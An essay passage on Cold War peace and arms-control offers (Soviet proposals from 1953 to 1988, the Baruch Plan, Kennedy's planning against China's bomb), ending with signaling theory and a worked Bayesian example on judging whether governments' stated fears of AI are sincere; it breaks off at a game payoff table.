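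### The spring after Stalin

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. At the funeral, Georgy Malenkov, the new premier, promised a policy of cooperation, and on 15 March he told the Supreme Soviet that Moscow and Washington could settle their disputes by negotiation. Over the next few months the Communist side in Korea gave way on the exchange of prisoners, the issue that had held up an armistice for more than a year, and Moscow dropped its claims to Turkish territory.

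American intelligence had not predicted this. In its estimate of 12 March, it expected "unremitting hostility to the West", as quoted in *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a study of how American officials read Soviet attempts at reassurance. Four weeks later Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told the National Security Council that there had been "quite shattering departures" from Stalin's policies.

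The surprise did little to change the theory. In an analysis written before the Korean armistice, the CIA found a peace offensive "easily explainable" as the flexible tactics familiar from earlier Soviet policy. On this reading, Moscow would end a dangerous war, make trouble for the Americans in Europe and gain a breathing spell. The analysts found events inside the Soviet Union harder to explain, since Stalin's plans for his succession seemed to have gone wrong. They were right to be puzzled, because changes at home were harder to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. Any friendly gesture abroad could be a tactic, so they could learn little from another one.

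John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen's brother, had a different objection. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 136th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records his 11 March argument with C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare. Jackson wanted the president to propose a conference of the four powers' foreign ministers on German unity and disarmament. Dulles replied that this would ruin the European Defense Community, a planned West European army with German troops, which several parliaments had yet to ratify. He also expected the Soviets to delay and obstruct. But his worry about the European army did not depend on Malenkov being insincere, because a genuine offer to reunite Germany would have threatened the plan even more than a sham one.

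Eisenhower shared his doubts about a conference but wanted to say something hopeful. An early draft of his speech, preserved by the State Department, included the line "We care only for sincerity, tested by deeds." In the final version, *The Chance for Peace* (1953), which he delivered to newspaper editors on 16 April, he named deeds that would count, including an armistice in Korea, the release of prisoners still held from the Second World War, and a treaty to end the occupation of Austria. He also asked for a free and united Germany and independence for Eastern Europe, which no Soviet leader was likely to grant. Two days later Dulles gave the same audience a much harsher speech.

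The Soviet press responded moderately at first. According to the CIA's *Text of TASS Report on President Eisenhower's Speech*, the French ambassador in Moscow thought it "admirable" that the Americans were taking over the Russian monopoly of the peace campaign. By August Malenkov had his own demands, and each side was waiting for the other to act. Gascoigne (1953), in *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union*, reported that Malenkov wanted the West to stop opposing a five-power peace pact and to settle Germany on the terms agreed at Potsdam in 1945. Malenkov added that it was not enough for politicians in Britain and elsewhere to admit that disputes could be settled.

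Whether anyone missed a chance depends on what Malenkov could have delivered. Larson, in *Anatomy of Mistrust*, counts the two years after Stalin's death among five possible turning points in the Cold War, and argues that Soviet and American goals were often compatible enough for an agreement. Mastny, in *Promarněné příležitosti po Stalinově smrti*, an essay on the same period, thinks the question of missed opportunities cannot be answered conclusively, and prefers to ask why the two sides did not move closer together. Bowen notes that Mastny also questions how serious the proposals were, given the nature of the Soviet system.

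Malenkov probably did want calmer relations. He wanted to move money from arms to consumer goods, and his unorthodox warning in 1954 about the ruin of civilisation also suggests he was sincere. It is less clear that the Soviet leadership would have compromised on Germany. In June 1953 Soviet tanks put down an uprising in East Germany, and soon afterwards the leadership arrested Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, whom his colleagues accused of wanting to abandon socialism there. Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955. If the United States had taken up his offer in 1953, it would have been dealing with a leader who was willing to negotiate but had a weak hold on his own government.

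### Austria passes the test

The four wartime allies had occupied Austria since 1945. The Austrian treaty was among the easiest deeds on Eisenhower's list to check, because Soviet troops would either leave the country or stay.

The West had helped to delay the Austrian treaty. Knight, a historian of British policy in occupied Austria, found that American strategic worries had hindered an agreement in 1949, and that by the time Washington was ready to agree, Moscow had lost interest. In 1952 the Western powers proposed a shorter treaty that left out Soviet economic claims. An article in *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* (1992) reports that the National Security Council allowed Dulles to abandon this draft in late April 1953, days after Eisenhower's speech. But Washington would not reject it publicly, so the Soviets refused to resume the talks.

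The Soviet Union changed course in early 1955. In April, Austrian leaders went to Moscow and agreed that their country would be neutral, which made a treaty possible. The four foreign ministers signed it in Vienna on 15 May, and the occupying troops left that autumn. The Soviet army had given up territory in central Europe, as Eisenhower had asked.

Two days after the signing, Eisenhower and Dulles went on radio and television together. Eisenhower spoke of a possible new dawn, and Dulles said that recent events might have turned the tide of history. They were less impressed in private. Bowen quotes a summary of their views from that August, in which they wrote that recent Soviet moves "were designed to meet, and did measurably meet, the Western demand for 'deeds'". They concluded that Soviet leaders had changed their policies out of need, without changing their basic purpose. Eisenhower had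 asked for deeds as a test of sincerity, but he and Dulles discounted the one they got because the Soviets had intended it to meet that demand.

They had some reason to be cautious. Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence* shows that the Kremlin presented neutral Austria as an example of what other Western countries might gain by declaring neutrality. West Germany had joined NATO six days before the treaty was signed, and Soviet leaders hoped that Germans would notice Austria's example. They were also prepared to use force where they thought they had more to lose, as they did in Hungary the next year. The treaty was good evidence that Moscow would trade territory for neutrality, but it wasn't a reliable guide to the rest of Soviet foreign policy.

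Scholars were slow to study such episodes. Larson (1987), in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, blames Cold War hostility, which made it unthinkable that the superpowers might share interests or quietly cooperate to control their conflict.

### "Too good to be true"

On 10 May 1955, the Soviet delegation to a UN disarmament subcommittee in London presented a plan that adopted most of a British and French proposal from June 1954. Under that proposal, the powers would cut their armies and abolish nuclear weapons in stages, supervised by an international inspectorate. The Soviet Union had first rejected it, then accepted it as a basis for talks in September 1954, then backed away in February 1955. The new Soviet plan included the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also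 added a ban on nuclear tests. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said the plan looked too good to be true.

This plan would have cut the Soviet army as well as the American arsenal, unlike the Stockholm Appeal or the ban that Stalin pressed for in 1951.

Soviet leaders seem to have assumed, wrongly, that Britain and France spoke for Washington. According to Bowen, Dulles told the National Security Council on 19 May that the American and Anglo-French positions were very far apart. Eisenhower did not know how they differed, and Harold Stassen, his new disarmament adviser, had to explain.

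Dulles thought Moscow had made the offer because it could no longer afford the arms race. But Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in July that the Soviet government could keep up the race without serious danger to itself. Even if Dulles was right, this was a poor reason to turn the offer down, because a government that cannot afford an arms race has a strong reason to want it to end.

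Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed the Soviets were buying time to catch up in nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs had already argued in 1954 that international tension served Communist aims, so an agreement merely to reduce it would defeat Moscow's purposes. That reasoning implied that any Soviet offer to relax tension was insincere.

At the Geneva summit on 21 July, Eisenhower offered his own plan, Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange details of their military bases and allow each other to take aerial photographs. The plan was a serious answer to the fear of surprise attack. It would also help the United States find targets in a closed country, and the administration used that argument to win Radford over. Dulles expected Moscow to refuse and welcomed the favourable publicity. When Moscow did refuse, many in Washington took the refusal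 as proof that the May proposals had been a trick.

On 6 September Stassen told the subcommittee that the United States was placing a reservation on all the positions it had held before Geneva. In effect, it suspended proposals it had defended for years, just when the Soviet Union had accepted many of them. *Negotiations and Propaganda, 1954–1964* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), written for the US government's disarmament agency, puts this period under the heading "Soviet Demarche and U.S. 'Reservation'".

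Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* used declassified American documents to show that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. Evangelista concluded that the 1955 talks were not a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory model in which both players would rather cooperate than fight but each fears that the other will cheat. A convincing sign of good faith can help such players, but even perfect proof of sincerity will not help if one side prefers to have no agreement. If he is right, misreading the Soviet offer was not the main reason Americans rejected it.

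The offer still did not settle how freely inspectors could search for hidden weapons. They would have watched ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs of an attack, but the Soviets acknowledged in the text that a state could make nuclear weapons in secret and escape detection. Inspectors in 1955 also had no way to count the bombs already in storage, and better drafting could not have changed that. Eisenhower said in February that he would accept abolishing nuclear weapons, even without cuts in armies, if someone showed him a really foolproof system, but nobody could.

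Soviet archives have not settled the motive either. In July 1955 Nikita Khrushchev told the Central Committee that earlier Soviet plans had been too easy for Western governments to refuse, and that the new one was meant to "knock all of the trumps out of the hands of the imperialists". Bowen takes the proposal as a sincere attempt to reassure the West, because Khrushchev wanted to save money on the army and have the Americans recognise Soviet power. But Khrushchev's words also fit an attempt to win a public argument. He could have wanted both and been content with either. The Americans could have found out by negotiating over the inspectors, but after September they had no agreed position to negotiate from.

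### Troop cuts that nobody could count

Khrushchev then began to cut his army without waiting for a treaty. In August 1955 Moscow announced a reduction of 640,000 men, and in May 1956 another of 1.2 million. These cuts reduced the one military advantage that had frightened Western Europe since 1945.

American officials found reasons to discount the Soviet troop reductions. Stassen complained that the Soviets had never published the size of their forces, so nobody could tell what forces would remain after the first reduction. Eisenhower said the Soviets were copying his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons instead of large armies. Dulles thought they needed workers for their farms and factories and hoped to turn West Germans against rearmament. He also pointed out that a government could recall trained men to service. American intelligence expected the smaller army to be more effective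 in a nuclear war.

Soviet documents have since shown that the reductions were real. Bowen reports that the army had about 5.4 million men when Stalin died and 4.4 million by January 1956, and that Moscow eventually cut more men than it had announced. The documents also explain some of the confusion, because they show that the figure of 5.763 million that outsiders long accepted for 1955 was almost a million too high. The same cuts would have been much more persuasive if Moscow had given an honest count and let foreigners check it.

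Many of the American explanations for the cuts were also true. Khrushchev thought nuclear weapons had made large armies less useful, and he wanted the men in civilian jobs. Neither motive made the cuts less reassuring to West Germans who feared a Soviet invasion. Dulles and Eisenhower wanted to know whether Moscow had become friendly, and missed the smaller but more useful fact that it was reducing its capacity to invade. Americans had good reason to doubt Moscow's friendliness after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956 and Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with rockets during the Suez crisis.

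### Gorbachev stops testing

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration declined. Its officials said that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests, that the United States needed to test new weapons, and that nobody could verify a halt. They also remembered how Khrushchev had ended the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Gorbachev extended his moratorium several times while the Americans carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987.

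The Soviet military gave up more than a year and a half of tests during the pause, but this did little to change minds in the White House. A country that has recently finished testing can stop for a while without losing much, and can start again whenever it likes.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites for research on verification. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged it on the Soviet side. By July, American seismologists were recording ground motion at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Their instruments helped show that small underground explosions could be detected at a distance through the region's hard rock.

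Americans had said for decades that the Soviet Union would never let foreign inspectors near its secret sites, but now Americans were running recording stations next to one of the most secret. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year if the Soviets also held back, although the measure did not become law. The stations answered the objection about verification, but the administration still refused a ban because it wanted to continue its own tests even if it could catch the Soviets cheating.

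The scientists' access had limits. When Soviet testing resumed, they had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

### A plan to abolish nuclear weapons

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of 1999, in three stages. In the first, the superpowers would halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. They would also have to give up weapons in space, which meant the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield.

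Many of Reagan's advisers called the plan propaganda, and their suspicion was reasonable. The plan was sweeping, its most difficult stages were years away, and its first stage would have stopped an American programme that Moscow feared. According to some later Soviet accounts, General Staff officers had helped draft it expecting Washington to refuse. Reagan was more interested, because he also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He wrote in his diary that it was at the very least a good propaganda move, and that turning it down would be hard to explain.

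Gorbachev was apparently serious about his January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, though his generals thought it was for show. At Reykjavik that October, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish all their ballistic missiles, and perhaps all nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because they disagreed over the missile shield. An observer in January could not have learned from the plan's text that Gorbachev meant it. The plan looked serious in retrospect because he began to carry out parts of it separately, on terms the Americans had asked for.

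### Missiles, inspectors and tanks

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty on medium-range missiles depend on limits to Reagan's missile defense program. This brought him close to Reagan's 1981 proposal that both sides give up these missiles altogether, which many people had thought Moscow would never accept. The Soviets were now accepting an American president's own plan, whereas in 1955 they had accepted one that the president did not want.

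Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors visited Soviet bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. They also kept a permanent post outside the factory at Votkinsk that had made many of them. Soviet inspectors had the same rights in the United States and kept a post in Utah.

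During the negotiations, the Americans had asked for the right to inspect any suspicious place at short notice. When the Soviets proved willing to accept very intrusive inspections, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors touring their own weapons plants and intelligence sites, and Washington dropped the demand. For forty years, each government had been able to ask for inspections knowing that the other would probably refuse, so neither would have to accept them.

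The treaty persuaded many people that Gorbachev was serious about missiles, but it also shifted the argument to conventional forces. Critics, including Brent Scowcroft, later President Bush's national security adviser, said the treaty left the Soviet army's superiority in Europe untouched and took away some of the weapons that had deterred an invasion. Their complaint was fair, and Bowen reports that Gorbachev cited it when he raised cuts in conventional forces with Reagan at the Washington summit.

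On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, without a treaty or anything in return. He would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Altogether he promised to remove 10,000 tanks from the European part of the Soviet Union and its allies' territory. An army needs tanks and bridging equipment to attack across the plains of Germany, and Western governments could observe their withdrawal.

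Bowen argues that American officials believed this announcement because Gorbachev was taking a political risk at home. Many Soviet officers opposed the cuts, and some Americans worried that his rivals would overthrow him over them. This risk explains the American reaction better than the size of the cuts alone, since Khrushchev's had been larger. But Khrushchev had also faced resistance from his army and party, and Washington gave him little credit for it. American officials in 1988 knew more about Soviet politics, and they had already seen the INF Treaty being carried out and Soviet troops beginning to leave Afghanistan.

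Even then, some of the most important sceptics remained unconvinced. In January 1989, two days after Bush took office, Scowcroft said on television that Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance and thought a "peace offensive" was the best way to do so. Bowen writes that Bush began to reassess Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta that December. By then the Berlin Wall had been open for more than three weeks, and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks while Communist governments fell in Eastern Europe. That restraint answered a doubt Americans had held since 1953 about Soviet power over the region, which missile cuts could not have done.

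William Wohlforth, a political scientist whom Bowen quotes, was struck by "how many unprecedented signals and gestures were needed" to reduce American uncertainty. Some of that caution was harmful, but some was justified, because Gorbachev's government was still hiding its germ weapons while it destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors.

### How many other offers were sincere?

These episodes cannot support a general rule, such as that suspicious governments usually mistake a frightened rival for a cunning one, because historians did not choose them at random. Osgood and Larres collected essays on 1953 in *The Cold War after Stalin's Death* partly because Soviet policy had changed so quickly and dramatically that year. Larson picked her cases as possible turning points. Few people write books about the routine, soon-forgotten disarmament proposals that Soviet diplomats brought to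 the United Nations.

Bowen's study comes closest to a count of these offers. Of the nine Soviet attempts at reassurance he examined, he judged that American officials misread four, including the Austrian treaty, the May 1955 proposals and the 1956 troop cuts. These figures can't show how often officials misread Soviet peace proposals in general, because he studied only offers meant to reassure and chose both successes and failures to compare theories of why officials believe such signals.

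Refusing an offer also removes the chance to test it. The Soviet Union could be caught breaking the Biological Weapons Convention because it had signed it, but nobody can know whether it would have kept the agreement it offered in May 1955. Archives can show what leaders said to each other at the time, but not what their successors would have done with the inspectors. Historians cannot tell from the known cases whether one in three dismissed offers was sincere, or one in thirty.

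## What happened when the leading nuclear power's offers were distrusted?

Soviet and Chinese leaders distrusted American offers, just as Washington distrusted Soviet ones. The United States built the first atomic bombs and stayed ahead in numbers for decades. When it proposed controls on them, governments with fewer or none wondered whether agreeing would mean losing their chance to catch up. China's leaders suspected that the 1963 test ban treaty would have this effect, and declassified American documents show that they were largely right.

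### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented its plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He began by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had once this system was working and there were penalties for breaking its rules, but Baruch gave no date for this.

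The penalties were the most contentious part. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to the Australian prime minister, quoted Baruch's list of offences, which ran from possessing a bomb illegally to interfering with the authority's work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to abolish that right in atomic matters.

The fear behind the plan was real and predated the quarrel with Moscow. In September 1944, before anyone had built a bomb and while the Soviet Union was still an ally, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, privately warned their government. They expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect anyone from the bigger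 bombs that would follow. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues worked these ideas into a report in March 1946, and Baruch took most of his plan from it.

Soviet leaders cared more about the order of the steps in the American plan than about the motive behind it. Foreigners would take control of Soviet mines and laboratories early, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Even after the United States gave up its bombs, its scientists would still know how to build them, whereas Soviet scientists would have had to stop work before learning how.

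Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament before inspection. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had. Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but the United States would not give up its bombs first and trust Stalin to admit inspectors later, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors first and trust Congress to give up the bombs later.

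On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Gromyko said that removing the veto violated the Charter. The lopsided vote shows why he wanted to keep it, since the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes on who had broken the rules. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that even delegates who praised Baruch in public called his clause removing the veto "unrealistic" in private. They had a point, because punishing a great power against its will would have meant war whatever the Charter said. The clause would therefore have added little protection, and it gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse.

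A better clause probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet scientists started their first reactor five days before the vote in New York. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. Its editors add that the two did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Historians disagree about the American offer. Some think it was generous and that Stalin would have refused it in any form, while others doubt that Washington would have given up its monopoly. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other required. That seems the safest reading, because it fits what both governments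 did without assuming that either lied about its fear.

### Atoms for Peace and Open Skies

President Eisenhower believed that governments should plan almost every policy with its effect on foreign opinion in mind. *Total Cold War* (Osgood, 2006) uses declassified records of American propaganda to show how this belief shaped two of Eisenhower's best-known proposals.

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency for peaceful uses such as medicine and electricity. Osgood sees the proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, as both a serious initiative and a propaganda campaign. American officials worried that fear of nuclear war would push other countries towards neutrality. Publicity about peaceful nuclear technology calmed that fear and drew attention away from the American arsenal,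 which grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

Soviet diplomats objected in 1954 that peaceful reactors would also produce material for bombs. The objection was easy for a rival to make, and it was correct. The plutonium in India's first nuclear explosive, in 1974, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

Open Skies, Eisenhower's aerial inspection plan, came partly from his special assistant Nelson Rockefeller. Shortly before the Geneva summit of July 1955, Rockefeller gave Secretary of State Dulles a copy of a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles complained that the president should not be getting such advice from outside the State Department, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955). Osgood finds that Rockefeller's reasons for Open Skies included its strategic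 value and its value as propaganda.

Eisenhower's planners thought a sound, workable proposal made the best propaganda, because it looked sincere and put the blame on whoever turned it down. So a memo about an offer's propaganda value does not prove that the offer was a sham.

By Eisenhower's account, Nikita Khrushchev told him at the summit that Open Skies was an espionage plot. Khrushchev had reason to think so, because the Soviet Union was the more secretive country and had more to reveal. Within a year, American U-2 planes were photographing Soviet territory without permission. Khrushchev also had an embarrassing weakness to hide, because he had far fewer long-range bombers than many Americans believed. But verification requires observation, so a government that treats all observation as espionage cannot accept any verification.

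Osgood concludes that the contest for public opinion made compromise harder, because accepting the other side's proposal looked like a defeat. He does not try to measure how many people the propaganda persuaded.

### China and the test ban

On 25 July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. All three countries had already tested many weapons and could go on testing underground. Six days later, China denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Chinese Government's statement *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) repeats the charge that the treaty was "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It says the three powers wanted to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and tie the hands of everyone else.

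Beijing proposed a conference of all countries' heads of government to abolish nuclear weapons. The text in Peking Review (1963) would have had every country promise not to use, trade, manufacture or test them. The proposal repeated the Stockholm Appeal on a larger scale, and it suited China for the same reason that the appeal had suited Stalin. The nuclear powers would have given up their arsenals in exchange for China giving up only a bomb that it was still more than a year from testing.

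In August Peking Radio accused the United States and the Soviet Union of colluding to keep nuclear weapons from China and called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". The State Department dismissed this as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The denial was accurate in one sense, since Moscow had not agreed to do anything about China's programme, but Kennedy had asked the Soviets to do so a month earlier.

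### What Kennedy's officials were planning

Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that "our primary purpose" in the test ban talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000), a study of declassified American papers. He thought a treaty without China would mean little, and he believed the Russians were as interested as he was in using one to put pressure on Beijing. The diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to him the next day that the United States and the Soviet Union together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

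In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China sign a test ban. The list included sabotage, a blockade, air attacks on nuclear sites and even the use of a small nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the cover memo, called open force unrealistic, partly because China might sign under pressure and then ignore the treaty. He thought it would work better with Soviet help. In June a Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, wrote a paper called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" (CHICOM was official shorthand for Communist China). His plan began with Soviet political persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes.

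Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow to finish the treaty. On 15 July Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant an attack. Khrushchev was not interested. He argued that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because the country without them always "shouted the loudest".

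The planning continued after the treaty. On 31 July, the day Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud, an assistant secretary of defence secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would do the most damage to China's nuclear programme. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington to propose a commando raid. Kennedy asked him whether planes could really carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that all this was "talk, not serious planning or real intent". That is hard to reconcile with the air strike plan the Joint Chiefs completed in December 1963, though no president approved an attack.

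Beijing was therefore right about Kennedy's intent but wrong, or at least premature, about Soviet collusion. In 1959 Moscow had stopped helping China build a bomb, but it would not join a campaign against a fellow Communist state, and Khrushchev refused to isolate China over the treaty while France was also staying out of it. Moscow did think gentler pressure could be useful. In October 1963 Gromyko told Kennedy that an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate".

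Kennedy's fear of a Chinese nuclear test was genuine too. One of his advisers recalled that he thought a test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s, and he expressed the fear in secret meetings, with no foreign audience to impress. He was also willing to make concessions for Soviet help. William Foster, the head of his disarmament agency, said Kennedy would have sacrificed a planned NATO nuclear fleet that Moscow disliked, even though his secretary of state thought the fleet was too important to the allies to give up.

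But he was afraid before anyone had studied the danger carefully. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in 1963 and concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. He expected that for years China would be within reach of American weapons but unable to strike back at the United States, and that its leaders would stay cautious. His colleagues already understood that China wanted a bomb partly as a deterrent. The National Security Archive quotes a State Department study from that October which said a bomb had "direct military value" to China for that purpose.

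An offer to limit a technology can come from real fear of it and still be designed to preserve a lead. Baruch's advisers dreaded an arms race, but they wanted to keep American bombs until controls covered every other country. Kennedy had a narrower fear, mainly of China getting the bomb. Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping a lead combines the same two motives, fear and staying ahead. The resemblance does not show that he or his Chinese critics had 1946 or 1963 in mind.

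### China gets the bomb

In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on whether to attack. He estimated that a strike would set China back perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt its plants underground. He thought other governments might accept an attack if China was openly breaking worldwide arms control agreements, but he expected China to test a bomb before such agreements existed. His reasoning gives some support to Beijing's suspicion of arms control, because a treaty that China refused to sign could have been used to justify bombing it.

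President Johnson and his advisers decided on 15 September 1964 to let China's nuclear test happen rather than attack without provocation. They still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action. Ten days later Bundy raised the idea with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower.

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October. It said the American nuclear threat had forced it to develop the weapon, promised never to use nuclear weapons first and again called for a total ban on them. Its claim that it was forced is partly fair, because Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. That was more than eight years before the test ban treaty, so the treaty did not cause China to build the bomb.

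The test also showed how little Washington had known. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that American analysts had considered unfinished. They had assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they thought Baotou had a reactor to make it. A commando raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

Chinese leaders behaved as cautiously as Johnson had predicted. The threat to China's nuclear sites came from the Soviet Union, during border fighting in August 1969.

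China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 as another fraud by the superpowers, but joined it in 1992. Under the treaty, only countries that exploded a bomb before 1967 count as nuclear powers, so China could sign it and keep its weapons. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, China signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, immediately after the United States did. It had finished its last series of tests two months earlier.

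## How can sincere fear be told from a tactic, and do the tests work for AI?

Historians can now read Stalin's letters and the minutes of Kennedy's meetings, but the officials who had to answer an offer at the time could only watch what the other government said and did. Since about 1970, political scientists have tried to work out which words and deeds ought to change a rival's mind. Their central idea is that a friendly act is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile government would have been less likely to do it than a sincere one.

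### Words, deeds and costs

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, laid much of the groundwork in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. He distinguished signals, which a government can easily send whether or not they are true, from indices, which are parts of its conduct that demand too much sacrifice, or are too closely tied to its character, to fake. According to Snyder's survey of his work, *Robert Jervis* (2000), scholars now usually call the first cheap talk and the second costly signals. For example, a speech about peace is cheap talk, while Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks from Eastern Europe was closer to a costly signal.

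*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can back up a message, called sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by taking a loss immediately, for example by mobilising troops. He ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, usually because people at home would punish him. An elected president can tie his hands more easily than a party chief whom voters can't remove, which is one reason Americans give less weight to Chinese promises than to their own.

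The two methods can overlap. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing becomes possible because mobilising costs money but also makes victory more likely. The same problem arises with AI. A national laboratory for testing models is expensive, but it also helps a country build models that work, so a government with no fear of AI might pay for one anyway. The expense of an act is therefore a poor guide to sincerity unless the act would cost an insincere government much more than a sincere one.

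### A worked example

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a rival government sincerely fears AI. When new evidence arrives, the official should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the rival is sincere divided by its probability if the rival is not. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| What the official sees | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | New chance of sincerity |
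|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement warning about AI | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| No costly act when one was possible | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 16% |
| A costly act, read in bad faith | 60% | 60% | 1 | 30% |

The statement barely changes the official's mind because almost any government would make it. Ten unrelated statements of this kind would raise the chance to 42 per cent, but repeating the same one adds almost nothing, because a government that has said once that AI must stay under human control will say it again whatever it believes.

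The last row shows a bad-faith reading, in which friendly and hostile acts alike confirm a rival's hostility. Someone who reads this way thinks an insincere government would be just as likely as a sincere one to make the costly gesture, so no gesture can change their estimate. By contrast, an ordinary sceptic who started with an estimate of only 5 per cent but accepted the other probabilities in the table would reach 24 per cent after one costly act, and 65 per cent after a second that was independent of the first.

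Officials rarely have such numbers, and people who disagree about China would disagree about every one of them. Still, trying to estimate them makes people say what they think an insincere China would do differently, and anyone who cannot name anything is reading China's actions in bad faith.

### How big should the gesture be?

A gesture can also be too risky for a sincere state to make. A frightened government that disarms may be in more danger than before if its rival does not disarm too. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that two trustworthy states can still reassure each other, provided that they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

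Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his argument with a simple game. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Neither knows whether the other is a security-seeker, which wants only to be safe, or an exploiter. The payoffs for a single meeting are these:

| Outcome | Security-seeker gets | Exploiter gets |
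|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

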